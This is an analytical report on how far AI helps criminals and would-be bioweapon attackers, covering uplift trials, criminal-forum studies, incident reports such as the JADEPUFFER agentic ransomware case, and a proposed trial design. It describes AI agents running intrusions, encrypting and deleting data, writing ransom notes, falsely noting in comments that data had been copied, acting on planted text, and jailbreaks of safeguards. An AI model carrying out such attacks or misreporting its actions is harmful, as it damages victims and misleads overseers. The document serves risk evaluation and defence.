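In the computer-based trial, models working alone often scored higher than the novices who were using them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 0.492 by itself, while novices with AI scored 0.253. On a set of general biology research questions, the scores were 0.605 and 0.422. Many of the novices would have done better by giving a model the question and submitting its answer unchanged.

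The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard questions from many fields, where novices with AI scored 0.278 and the best model alone scored 0.211. The researchers took this as a sign that human help is valuable on open-ended problems. I am wary of that conclusion because a few participants found questions from this test online, which led the researchers to stop using it early.

The same gap appears in hacking. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) followed 41 of the 95 people at a university hacking contest. Competitors had 24 hours to solve 17 new puzzles with Claude models from 2025. Everyone in the study could use AI, so it can't measure uplift. Most often, participants pasted in the whole puzzle with a short instruction such as "solve this". Users with more AI experience succeeded in 62% of their tasks, compared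 with 27% for those with less.

Tang and colleagues also ran four autonomous agents, programs in which a model plans and carries out its own steps, on the same puzzles. They paired each agent with three models, making 12 entrants. The best scored 4,900 of the 7,700 available points, which would have placed it second in the contest. It ran for about four hours and cost less than $100. The researchers concluded that the human competitors' poor instructions had often been the bottleneck.

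That is probably only part of the explanation. The best agents could install tools and run commands directly, while people typically copied commands from the chat to their computers and pasted the output back. The agents also had up to three attempts at each puzzle. Picking the best of 12 entrants after the event makes the agents look better than they were. With the weakest model, the winning agent scored only 1,100 points.

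AI experience could partly make up for a lack of hacking knowledge. Among people with little hacking knowledge, 64% of those with a lot of AI experience reached intermediate or high scores, while 85% of those without it solved one puzzle or none. These groups were small, and people who had chosen to learn about AI may have differed in other ways.

An even smaller study, *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026), followed one computer science student, who was also a co-author, for almost a year. The student used an AI hacking agent on puzzles from an Austrian competition, and the study compared the results with survey answers from 29 people who had tried the same puzzles. It concluded that the agent made it easier to get started. But results from one motivated student with six years of work experience in computing can't show how many novices would benefit.

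### Earlier trials of attack plans

Before these studies, researchers mostly tested whether AI helped people write plans. In a RAND study published in 2024, judges scored whole attack plans on whether they could work. Access to one model raised the scores slightly and access to another lowered them slightly, but neither difference was significant. The participants used public versions of the models, which sometimes refused to help.

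OpenAI's trial, also from 2024, scored parts of the process. Fifty biologists with PhDs and 50 students took part, and judges rated their answers for qualities such as accuracy and completeness. On a 10-point scale, GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy scores by 0.88 and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant.

In its 2025 trials, Anthropic asked people to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, which is one part of an attack, and scored each plan as a whole. According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, the gains were large enough to contribute to Anthropic's decision to put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4. Trials of this kind had only about 8 to 10 participants. In one of them, even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

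Suppose a plan has ten necessary parts and the writer gets nine right. A judge who scores each part would give it 90%, while a judge who asks whether the plan would work would give it zero. An AI that helped writers get nine parts right instead of five would look very helpful by the first method and useless by the second. Both scores would be accurate, but the second wouldn't show how close the plan came to working.

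### Newer models

The main results above all come from outdated models. METR (2026) counts four leading models released during the laboratory trial. Much of the evidence about 2026 models comes from other kinds of work, or from plans instead of experiments.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and had eight hours to speed up a program that trains AI. Those with Fable 5 matched the others' eight-hour results in about 4.4 hours, making them 1.8 times as fast. This shows that a newer model can help people considerably more than an older one. But a programmer can test a change quickly, while a novice in a laboratory may wait days to learn that an experiment has failed.

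In a 2026 Anthropic trial, PhD-level biologists planning for a catastrophic biological scenario scored 0.64 on average with AI and 0.37 with the internet alone. None of the plans was fully workable. The plans made with AI were clearly better, but the trial doesn't show whether anyone could have carried one out.

Newer models have also improved where the laboratory trial found a weakness. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that models have now saturated many benchmark tasks, and that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult tasks thought to matter for real-world risk. Given these findings and the reanalysis of the cloning task, a repeat of the trial today would probably find more help with choosing DNA and planning experiments, but the effect on hands-on work is harder to predict.

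The old trial is still useful because of its control group. Before it, experts disagreed about how many novices could do such work without AI, and METR points out that later trials can now be compared with a measured baseline. Researchers no longer have to guess whether the figure for the core sequence is closer to 7% or 20%, at least for similar novices in a similar laboratory.

### Do agents make novice trials obsolete?

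If a malicious user can hand a whole task to an agent, the user's own skill hardly matters. So for hacking and other computer work, testing the agent alone is often a better guide to the danger than a trial with novices. A trial's results would reflect the volunteers' inexperience with AI as well as the model's ability, and people are likely to get better at using AI.

Agents can already do much of the computer work in biology. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports that agents outperformed the median expert at designing DNA fragments, getting past DNA companies' checks and automating laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* describes a benchmark, introduced in November 2026, of 100 routine laboratory tasks in which agents interpret raw experimental data. An agent that did this reliably could tell a novice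 why an experiment had failed, which is one of Amodei's fears.

But somebody has to run the experiment that produces the data, unless the attacker has access to an automated laboratory. An agent's score doesn't show whether a novice can follow its instructions, notice contamination or keep going after a month of failures. Trials with people are still necessary for physical work, and they would be more informative if the volunteers first had plenty of practice with AI, since the four hours of training in the laboratory trial may not have been enough.

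Novices may also be the wrong people to test. The review suggests that users with some university training in biology may gain more than complete beginners, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. The experts in OpenAI's 2024 trial gained more than the students, though neither result was conclusive. METR warns that trials with teams of experts will be much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at original research is difficult to define.

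### What the volunteers didn't have to do

None of these trials measured real intent. Active Site paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study, and the work was legal. Even so, 25 of the 153 left early or missed too many sessions. Real attackers might be more determined than paid students, or might give up sooner.

The trials didn't test operational security either. Active Site's participants worked in an approved laboratory with materials the staff had bought. They never had to explain an order to a supplier, hide equipment from a neighbor or worry that an accomplice would talk to the police. People who wrote attack plans could describe how they would avoid detection, but they never had to do it in practice.

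The hacking competition also left out monetization. Competitors earned points by submitting a secret piece of text that proved they had solved a puzzle, so they never had to collect a ransom.

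## Whether AI supplies targeting, concealment and cashing out

Unlike the volunteers in the trials, criminals have to meet every requirement, and some of them use AI. Researchers have learned about this use mainly by reading what criminals write to one another and by investigating attacks.

### What criminals write about AI

Hughes and colleagues used CrimeBB, a Cambridge University archive of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels, covering more than 15 years. They searched it for words such as "GPT", "Claude", "prompt" and "model", and kept the whole discussion if any post matched. They then removed discussions that began before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which left 97,895 discussions from the period up to December 2025.

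That number overstates how much criminals talk about AI, because a word like "model" has other meanings and a single passing mention was enough for a discussion to be counted. When software grouped the discussions by subject, only 11 of the 122 subjects were about AI, and they never accounted for more than 100 discussions in a month. The software also missed some, as it couldn't assign 44% of the discussions in one forum's AI sections to any subject.

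Two researchers read about 3,200 of the discussions closely, and one of them went on to read more than 20,000 others. An AI model had picked out most of the 3,200 as being about AI-assisted programming. On its own, that selection would have greatly exaggerated how common such programming was. Random samples showed that other uses of AI were far more common.

The researchers compared what they read with two imagined futures. In the "stand-alone complex", named after a Japanese animated series, AI agents do the work of a whole gang. One person could buy these agents as a single product and live off the income. The product would combine all the services that the criminal market now sells separately. The other future is "vibercrime", after "vibe coding", which means telling an AI what a program should do and paying little attention to the code. Skilled criminals become somewhat more productive,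 and more beginners enter the market and sell badly made tools, but the business works much as before.

Hughes and colleagues found that AI gave only limited help to both skilled users and beginners. Skilled users saved time on ordinary programming that they would once have done by looking up error messages and copying other people's code. Beginners got much less out of AI, because they didn't know what to ask for and couldn't tell which part of the code had failed. They also needed it less, since ready-made attack tools already circulate on forums.

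Chatbots marketed to criminals, such as WormGPT, attracted much speculation and many requests for free access, but hardly any reports of success. From late 2024, ways around mainstream models' safeguards usually stopped working within about a week. The researchers concluded that even imperfect safeguards make misuse difficult enough to limit it at scale.

AI changed low-paid fraud and routine work more than hacking. People used it to fill websites with text that would earn advertising money, run fake social media accounts and carry on romance scams. Many of these schemes brought in only a few hundred dollars a week. AI also hurt some of these schemes. Website owners lost visitors to the AI summaries in search results, and romance scammers complained that lonely people were talking to chatbots instead. Hughes and colleagues advise governments not to panic about hacking. They think the use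 of AI for harassment, including fake sexual images, is more urgent.

### Learning crime from other people

Some newcomers to these forums want company and the respect of experienced hackers as much as knowledge, and a chatbot can't give them that respect. When one member posted instructions for using the Chinese model DeepSeek to disguise malware, another replied that a security analyst facing such work could finish the day's job in an hour. Members who had come to talk to humans also complained about people who filled the forums with AI-written posts.

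If people learn crime this way, an AI tutor replaces only part of what the forum gives them, because the forum also provides contacts who can vouch for a newcomer to a ransomware group. But the evidence comes from people who chose to join a forum. Someone who would rather work alone with an AI, as Amodei's disturbed loner might, has no reason to post there.

### The first half of 2026

Hughes and colleagues later extended their collection to July 10, 2026, bringing it to 175,290 discussions. The seven added months contributed about 77,000 of these, roughly four times as many per month as before. If the share of irrelevant discussions stayed about the same, criminals were talking about AI much more than they had been.

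From January, forum members also adopted Claude for programming on a large scale, as legitimate companies were doing. They mostly used it for the ordinary software that any business needs, and beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it. Those who used agents mostly had them do dull administrative work and run fake accounts. A typical discussion began with someone announcing a finished AI-assisted project and went on to complaints that it wasn't making any money, so programming was no longer what held these members back.

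The security firm Halcyon found a steeper rise. According to ZeroFox's *JADEPUFFER and the Arrival of Agentic Ransomware Threats*, Halcyon counted 38 posts mentioning AI in December 2025 and 1,486 in February 2026, across 77 Telegram channels, 20 forums and five markets. This 39-fold increase is hard to take at face value. The starting figure was so low that a few busy discussions or a change in which channels the firm watched could account for much of it. Neither count measures crime, because posts about AI also include news, jokes and advertisements.

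### Four crimes

Investigators' reports show AI doing far more of the hacking than the forum posts would suggest.

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data and extort money from at least 17 organizations. Claude helped choose which data to take and how much to demand. ZeroFox says the demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000 and that a person directed the campaign throughout.

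In July 2026, the cloud security firm Sysdig described an attack by an operator it named JADEPUFFER. Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER*, calls the attack the first documented case of ransomware that an AI agent ran from start to finish. The agent entered through a known flaw in a tool for building AI applications, searched for passwords, moved to a separate database server, encrypted 1,342 records and wrote a ransom note. It issued more than 600 sets of commands. After one failed login, it worked out the cause and submitted a correction within 31 seconds.

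The third case is an attack on schools in the UK by a partner of the ransomware group 3AM. The security firm Bitdefender never saw the attacker's computer and doesn't know which model was involved, if any. In *3AM Hits European Schools*, Baciu infers the use of AI mainly from timing. When a command failed, the next attempt came 40 to 101 seconds later, whether the attacker had changed one detail or rewritten everything. New tasks took minutes to begin. We would expect this pattern if a person chose each task and a model handled the retries. Baciu presents this explanation as an interpretation, and a person pasting results into a chatbot could produce a similar pattern.

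The fourth is the theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026, which the FBI blamed on North Korea, according to The Record. Futurism's account of Binance's own investigation describes months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool that belonged to Binance. The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that the hijacking was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

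| Case | What AI did | What people did | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data extortion, 2025 | Much of the hacking, and help with choosing data and setting demands | Directed the campaign | Who paid, and what happened to the money |
| JADEPUFFER's first attack, 2026 | Hacking, encryption, ranking of databases, the ransom note | Chose the victim, set up the servers, supplied stolen passwords | Who controls the Bitcoin address in the note |
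| 3AM attack on schools, 2026 | Probably repetitive steps and retries | Probably chose each objective | Which model, and who handled the ransom and laundering |
| Binance theft, 2026 | No known help beyond the hijacked tool | Prepared for months, held sham interviews | How the thieves will launder the money |

People supplied the intent in all four cases. AI's contribution is clearest in technical skill, although the agents mostly used old methods. For example, JADEPUFFER broke into a tool through a flaw that the tool's maker had fixed in April 2025, more than a year before Sysdig's report, but the server's owner had not installed the fix.

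AI may contribute most to crimes with the fewest requirements. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-linked group had used Claude to spy on about 30 targets, and that Claude had done 80% to 90% of the tactical work. State-linked spies don't have to collect a ransom, and their government is unlikely to arrest them. Hughes and colleagues mention a rebuttal suggesting that many of these attempts failed, so the percentage measures Claude's share of the work, not the group's success.

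### Choosing victims and setting prices

In the documented cases, AI has helped more with deciding what to take and how much to demand than with choosing the victim.

According to HSToday's *The ‘First’ AI-Run Ransomware Attack Still Needed a Human to Begin*, Clark told CyberScoop a few days after the first report that a person had picked JADEPUFFER's victim. He added that somebody had obtained the database passwords in a separate, earlier break-in. "From start to finish" therefore meant from the later break-in to the ransom note.

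Once inside, the agent ranked the victim's databases by the return it expected from attacking them, then deleted them. The agent wrote in its comments that it had already copied the data to another server, but Sysdig found no evidence of a copy. An extortionist who destroys the only copy has nothing to sell back, so the agent identified what was valuable but failed to use it.

The 2025 extortion campaign is better evidence that AI can help with target judgment, because Claude advised on how much to demand. LockBit's partners had already done such work themselves, quoting victims' bank balances and insurance contracts to them. An AI that reads stolen files quickly would let one person do this for many victims at once, which might ease the difficulty Cl0p seems to have had with its thousands of victims. The published figures are demands, however, so nobody outside the campaign can say whether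 the prices were good. Goldberg and his partners, for example, got only about an eighth of what they demanded in Tampa.

JADEPUFFER's operator chose a better target the second time. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) describes new ransomware, used about three weeks later, that was designed to lock trained AI models and the data behind them. Companies often keep poor backups of these, and Clark estimates that rebuilding one model costs $75,000 to $500,000. Sysdig sells security for AI systems, so it has a reason to emphasize such losses, but the target still made sense for an extortionist. It is unknown whether the idea came from the operator or the AI.

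### Staying hidden

AI has helped criminals get past security software. Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion* (2026) reports that an attacker used AI to build a system that tests malware against companies' detection software and improves whatever is caught. Sophos connected the attacker to ransomware and data theft. According to ZeroFox, people still oversaw the attacks and negotiated with the victims.

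Hughes and colleagues had found no credible account on the forums of AI making malicious software harder to detect, but the attacker Sophos found may not have wanted to tell anyone. Sophos discovered the system because a computer running the malware set off alerts, so at least some of the software wasn't yet good at avoiding detection.

Forum members used AI to hide fake accounts from websites. Social media companies look for accounts that post the same text or act at regular intervals, and AI makes it easier to vary the text and imitate human behavior. Hughes and colleagues consider this one of the more important uses they saw. It still took a lot of human effort, and it helps fake accounts avoid bans but doesn't protect their owners from arrest.

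None of the documented cases shows AI keeping anyone from being identified, and in some ways it has exposed its users. Sysdig recognized JADEPUFFER's agent as AI partly because it filled its code with comments explaining what it was doing and why. The operator also used the same email address in both attacks, which let Sysdig connect them. Criminals who use a commercial model also let its developer see what they are doing, as happened with the extortionist of 2025.

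Criminals can hide from the developer by running an open model on their own computers or by using someone else's account. ZeroFox describes a growing trade in stolen access to the major AI companies' models. If the police trace the use of a stolen account, they will first find the customer it was stolen from.

### Getting paid

JADEPUFFER's first attack was very unlikely to succeed as extortion. The agent created an encryption key, displayed it once and never saved it, so the operator probably couldn't have restored the data for a victim who paid. The Bitcoin address in the ransom note is a standard example from Bitcoin's technical documentation. The agent may have reproduced it from its training data, in which case any ransom would have gone to a stranger. But the address works and has received about 46 bitcoins over the years, so Clark can't rule out that it belongs to the operator.

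*The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026) quotes Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security firm Expel, who thinks the operator looks like an amateur. The ransom note did contain a Bitcoin address, contrary to what Walton says, but his point largely holds because a competent extortionist would have checked where the money was going.

Other attackers that ZeroFox describes also had enough technical skill to do damage but not enough to be paid reliably for it. FunkSec, an inexperienced group that wrote its ransomware with AI's help, claimed more than 85 victims in December 2024. Its demands averaged only about $10,000, and it handled its encryption keys so carelessly that the security company Avast could release a free recovery tool. In a 2026 case, AI reportedly introduced a fault into the Sicarii ransomware that made victims' data impossible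 to recover.

Such mistakes are easy to correct, however. JADEPUFFER's first attack was worthless as a business because it didn't save the key, but within three weeks it launched a second with ransomware that stored its keys properly. The note told victims to email for payment instructions. The operator still had no payment page, no website for publishing stolen files and, as far as Sysdig could tell, no stolen files to publish, so a victim with good backups would have had little reason to pay.

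ZeroFox expects established ransomware groups to be slower than amateurs to let an agent run an entire attack, because victims pay only if they believe they will get their files back. A few cases of agents destroying data could hurt a group's reputation for years. These groups are more likely to use AI for separate parts of an attack and leave the negotiation to people.

AI has clearly helped criminals get money through fraud, where the victim hands it over willingly. In a romance scam, persuading the victim and getting paid are almost the same task. One forum member claimed to answer messages in a cloned voice and to appear on video with a false face when a victim wanted more proof. Most people who tried such schemes apparently earned little. Some advised charging more for conversations with a real person, now that customers had become suspicious of machines.

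But fraudsters also have to move the money afterward. Hughes and colleagues found almost no discussion on the forums of AI agents for cashing out, and no market for them. They would have expected at least some shared guides by now if the tools worked well. The absence may be because criminals can already hire launderers, in which case AI would add little.

### The 84% figure

According to the 2026 Ransomware Risk Report, 84% of surveyed victims had experienced ransomware attacks in which criminals exploited AI. CBS News covered the report in October 2026 under the headline *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*. But the 84% is a share of victims, and the share of attacks could be much lower.

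Suppose that each victim had been attacked five times and that 30% of attacks involved AI. If the attacks were independent, the share of victims with at least one AI-linked attack would be

$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 83\%$$

The figure also depends on what victims can know. Bitdefender's specialists had detailed records of the 3AM attack and still couldn't confirm that a model was involved. A company manager answering a survey usually has less evidence, perhaps a well-written phishing email or a remark from a consultant. Some victims will have wrongly suspected AI, and others will have missed it.

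An attack can also count as "linked" to AI when AI contributed very little. VPN Central's *IBM finds ‘Slopoly,’ likely AI-generated malware linked to Hive0163 ransomware attack* describes an attack in which AI probably wrote one program. IBM considered the program technically mediocre, though it helped the attackers keep their access. Both this attack and JADEPUFFER's, in which AI carried out the whole intrusion, would count as linked to AI. The survey may well show that AI has become common in ransomware, but it can't show how much AI contributed or which requirements it met.

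In the same survey, 44% of victims said that attackers had exploited the victims' own AI systems. If that is even roughly right, the Binance thieves used a fairly common method when they hijacked the exchange's tool. Tests of what a model can do for an attacker would miss this route, because the attacker doesn't need to supply a model.

### Which attackers come to light

Careless attackers are more likely to be discovered, so known cases give a distorted picture of what AI does for crime. In a hypothetical group of 100 attackers who use AI, 50 are careless and 50 are careful. Investigators find 40% of the careless attackers and 2% of the careful ones, or 20 and 1 respectively. If 80% of careless attackers and 20% of careful ones fail to get paid, the true failure rate is 50%, but the rate among the 21 known cases is about 77%. JADEPUFFER, FunkSec and Sicarii may look incompetent partly for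 this reason.

Sysdig's first report on JADEPUFFER mentions planted text that the agent read and acted on, and the same server was still open to attack three weeks later. Both details suggest that researchers were using the server at least partly as bait. Bait is a good way to observe an agent, but it mostly catches attackers who don't examine their targets closely.

Developers miss different things because they see only their own users. Anthropic could describe the 2025 campaign because the criminal used Claude. It wouldn't have seen the same campaign run with an open model, and it can't trace the money after a victim pays. Security companies see their customers' networks, and they have products to sell. ZeroFox, itself a security company, warns that claims about well-known ransomware groups adopting AI agents come from marketing material and prove unsupported when traced to their sources.

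Some uses of AI are also easier to recognize than others. Code with long explanatory comments and retries at machine speed stand out in an attack's records. A criminal who asks a chatbot which companies in an industry are likely to pay, or has it polish a negotiation message, leaves nothing unusual for the victim to find. The known cases therefore probably understate how much AI helps criminals choose targets and make money from attacks, compared with how much it helps them hack.

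Publicity, on the other hand, can make a handful of AI cases seem like a trend. Ransomware gangs hit thousands of organizations in the first half of 2026, and most of those attacks attracted no attention, but an attack that involves AI makes the news.

The forum study covers only forums that anyone can join, which is the opposite problem from the incident reports. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that closed groups may behave differently and that some communities have moved to Discord or Telegram, but they argue that a really useful tool would normally lead to a market on the open forums. ZeroFox, which also watches Telegram and has covert contacts among criminals, agrees that nobody was selling a complete AI attack kit as of August 2026. It did find chatbots for criminals at about $50 a month and plenty of stolen access to mainstream models.

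ZeroFox thinks the people able to build such a kit are keeping it for themselves, and that silence from the established groups shouldn't reassure anyone. The economics of ransomware partly support this. Groups like LockBit rented out their software because they needed partners to carry out the attacks. Someone whose AI could replace those partners would have less reason to sell it, since every customer would be a competitor and a possible informer. The market Hughes and colleagues were looking for might therefore never appear, even if the stand-alone complex did.

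## How to test the full set of requirements

Incident reports and forum posts reveal little about attackers who gave up early or were never discovered. A trial can fill part of that gap because the researchers see everyone who fails and where. No published trial seems to have covered every requirement of an attack, so the design below is a proposal, but researchers have already tried several of its parts.

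### The closest trial so far

The nearest equivalent is a study that the AI Security Institute commissioned from RAND. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave 157 people three simulated attacks to complete, each a chain of hacking tasks. Half of the participants could use leading models from 2025.

Hardly anyone finished the two harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, completion rates were higher with AI by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical backgrounds, but the estimates were generally not statistically significant. Novices gained most on the first questions of a chain. Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave them some basic skills, or the motivation to continue, instead of helping equally with everything. They recommend that future studies focus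 on bottleneck tasks, where a little help could quickly lead to more successful attacks. But a trial of hacking tasks can find only the bottlenecks within hacking.

The results were also soon out of date. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, 2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, using models available in April 2026, a month before RAND published the trial. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, while the human participants had up to eight hours. Solving all the challenges cost less than $20 in total, and the instructions required no real knowledge of hacking.

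Sperisen and colleagues conclude that tests now need active defenders who can detect an attack and respond. Adding them would make the technical part harder and also test some operational security, which a passive network can't do. Now that agents can do so much of the hacking, a new trial could focus mostly on the other requirements.

### What a trial can and can't cover

Researchers can test some requirements directly. For others they have to rely on expert judgment or on data from outside the trial.

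| Requirement | How to test it | What researchers have done |
|---|---|---|
| Technical skill | A model alone, or volunteers on a practice network | Several trials and end-to-end exercises |
| Planning | Volunteers write plans and judges score them | Several trials of attack plans |
| Target judgment | Volunteers choose among fictitious organizations | Proposal |
| Operational security | Investigators grade what volunteers did and planned | Separate grading is a proposal |
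| Monetization | Specialists in negotiation and money laundering grade it | Proposal |
| Intent and number of attackers | Crime records, surveys, intelligence | Estimates in risk models |

A test of target judgment can have right answers if the researchers invent the companies. They could write a file on each one, covering its finances, insurance and backups, and decide beforehand the most it would pay. A volunteer would fail by choosing a company that would never pay or by demanding more than the chosen company's maximum.

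No trial can measure intent, because paying volunteers to play criminals doesn't show how many people would become criminals. GovAI gives a high rating to the evidence on how many people have the education and money for a biological attack, since direct data exist, but a low rating to the evidence on how many would try, though national security agencies may have private data.

### A fictitious extortion

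In the proposed trial, each volunteer would try to extort money from one of 20 invented companies. The researchers would base the task on a crime script to make sure it included the dull steps. The volunteer would have to choose a company, get into a practice network, set a demand and negotiate with someone playing the victim. The volunteer would also explain in writing how to avoid arrest and how to make the ransom spendable. Graders would pass or fail each explanation.

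Half of the volunteers would have AI. In each half, some would do everything themselves, and the rest would get expert help with every requirement but one. For example, one group would handle monetization after experts had taken care of the hacking, the choice of victim and the concealment. If the help always worked, only monetization could stop these volunteers, so their completion rate would be the pass rate for monetization.

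The experts would provide finished results, such as access to the practice network, without explaining how they got them. This would give every volunteer the same help and avoid teaching them how to commit crimes.

The table shows invented results for the groups without AI.

| What the volunteer has to do | Share who complete the case |
|---|---|
| Technical skill only | 50% |
| Target judgment only | 40% |
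| Operational security only | 25% |
| Monetization only | 20% |
| All four, if the abilities are independent | 1% |

Monetization is the most limiting step here. Perfect help with it would let five times as many people finish as can without help, while perfect help with hacking would only double the number.

The groups with expert help resemble ransomware criminals, who can hire people with most of the skills they lack. The volunteers who do everything themselves are more like a would-be mass killer who can't hire help. The same trial could therefore show how much AI adds for both kinds of attacker.

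A pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory used a looser version of this idea. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Experts helped anyone who got stuck. On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI finished, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large would still occur about half the time. Because people got help whenever they needed it, we can't tell how many would have finished alone. In the proposed trial, both who got help and what they got help with would be assigned at random.

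Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend dividing a procedure into segments that people can attempt even if they failed the previous one. Otherwise, researchers learn almost nothing about the later steps, because so few people reach them.

### What each result would mean

If attackers' main obstacle is a lack of technical skill, the volunteers who have to supply only that skill should have the lowest completion rate without AI, and AI should raise it a great deal. If Lyne and MacColl are right about ransomware, the lowest rate should be among the volunteers who have to supply only monetization or only target judgment.

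Whether to use single-skill or whole-chain scores depends on how AI's effect on separate requirements compares with its effect on volunteers who do all of them.

| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| AI multiplies the pass rate for hacking and the rate of full completion by about the same factor | A hacking score is a good guide to AI's effect on the whole attack |
| AI greatly raises the pass rate for hacking but hardly changes full completion | The people it helps still lack something else, so the hacking score overstates its effect |
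| AI helps a little with each requirement and a lot with full completion | Small gains multiply, and separate tests could miss the danger |
| AI helps with no single requirement but raises full completion | It helps people persist or combine the parts |

The third result is easy to overlook. If the abilities were independent, an AI that made success at each of the four requirements 1.4 times as likely would make completing all four about 3.8 times as likely.

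The researchers should write down these interpretations before they start. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested asking specialists and decision makers beforehand what the results would imply about the real world. A developer that did this would find it harder to explain away an unwelcome result. The same expert warned that finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule out uplift on others. Finding none in an extortion trial, for example, would be only weak evidence about invoice fraud, and even weaker evidence about pathogens.

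### How many people it would take

The usual aim is 80% power, meaning that a trial has a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. With a two-sided 5% test, which looks for both improvement and harm, the number of people needed in each group is about

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the success rates without and with AI, and $\bar p$ is their average. The table applies this to four cases.

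| What the trial measures | Without AI | With AI | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full completion | 5% | 10% | 435 |
| One task, with the cell culture rates from Active Site's trial | 55.3% | 68.8% | About 200 |
| Full completion in the invented extortion | 1% | 2% | About 2,320 |
| Monetization only, with expert help on the rest | 20% | 40% | 82 |

The last two rows describe the same improvement, because doubling the pass rate for monetization also doubles the rate of full completion. Expert help lets a study detect that improvement with about 1/28 as many people.

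Testing all four requirements this way would take eight groups of 82, or 656 people. But those groups can't show whether people who pass one requirement also tend to pass the others. To find that out, the researchers also need two groups of 435 volunteers who attempt all four requirements, which would bring the trial to about 1,500 people. Only three of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had more than 1,000. Even at that size, the trial could not detect a rise in full completion from 1% to 2%, though it could detect one from 5% to 10%.

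Testing four requirements also makes a false positive more likely. If AI had no effect, there would be a 19% chance that at least one of the four comparisons looked significant. The stricter standard in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* would cut this to 2%, but each of the eight groups would then need about 139 people. To test whether AI helps more with one requirement than another, the researchers would need about twice as many people per group, because both gains are uncertain.

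Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that uplift studies shouldn't seek statistical power, because people vary too much in aptitude and motivation, and that detailed observation is more useful. Observation can explain why people fail. In the group's preliminary work, for example, an AI kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that didn't have one. But a developer deciding whether to release a model also has to know how often people succeed, and ten volunteers are too few to show that.

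Testing each person both with and without AI would save money. An experiment for IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, used a similar design to study hackers' psychology. Participants did pairs of similar hacking challenges, and different groups did the control and treatment versions in different orders. This design could work for short tasks such as choosing a victim. It would work less well for the whole extortion, because people who used AI first would remember what they had learned from it.

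Researchers can find many faults cheaply by having AI agents try the case before any volunteers do. They would also have to reset the practice network after every attempt. In RAND's retest, one model used the progress another had left behind.

### Credit for partial progress

When few people finish, researchers can learn more by recording how far each person got. Researchers in the laboratory trial with novices did this, and they argue that people who get further are more likely to finish eventually. That is plausible if people only need more time, but wrong if a later step stops nearly everyone.

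Suppose an attack has eight steps and the seventh stops almost everybody. One AI moves 30 of 100 people from step two to step six. Another moves three of 100 from step seven to step eight, which completes the attack. The first AI raises average progress by 1.2 steps and the second by 0.03, so a test that scored average progress would give the first AI a score 40 times as high, even though only the second adds any completed attacks.

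A better score would weight each step by the chance that someone who reaches it will finish. In the example, reaching step six would add almost nothing to the score. Researchers could estimate these chances from volunteers whom the experts helped past the earlier steps, though they might be less capable than people who got there on their own. The score should also go down if AI helped people start but made them no better at the step where most fail.

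Extortionists who never get paid can still do damage, so the trial should record separately whether the volunteer damaged the company and whether they got paid. Otherwise, a model could look safe even if it enabled many attackers who did damage but failed to collect any money.

### Grading without an answer key

The graders have no list of correct answers for operational security and monetization. Investigators know most about criminals who got caught, so their standards may not fit methods that have worked undetected for years.

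Records of terrorism have the opposite problem. GovAI warns that they probably miss more failures than successes. It cites a database of 581 attempts by terrorists to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, of which 263, or 45%, succeeded. If half of the failed attempts went unrecorded, the true success rate would be about 29%.

Researchers could check the graders by giving them disguised accounts of closed cases. Some would describe criminals caught within weeks, and others would describe people like Goldberg, who avoided arrest for about two years. If the graders couldn't tell the two groups apart, their marks for the volunteers would mean little. Passing wouldn't prove that they could recognize a criminal who was never caught.

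Written answers also make keeping a plan secret look easier than it is, since a volunteer can write "tell no one" in a few seconds. In studies that GovAI cites, 21% to 76% of lone attackers revealed something about their plans, depending partly on what the researchers counted.

AI could also raise the marks by making a bad plan sound professional. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that superficial fluency can raise scores. To reduce this problem, an assistant could rewrite every plan in the same plain format before the graders see it.

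### Ethics and secrecy

An ethics board should review the trial before it begins. Active Site designed its laboratory tasks so that they didn't connect biologically or chemically, and the extortion case could keep its parts separate similarly. The practice network could contain only flaws created for the trial, and the ransom would be play money. Volunteers shouldn't get feedback on their plans for avoiding arrest or laundering money, because that would train them.

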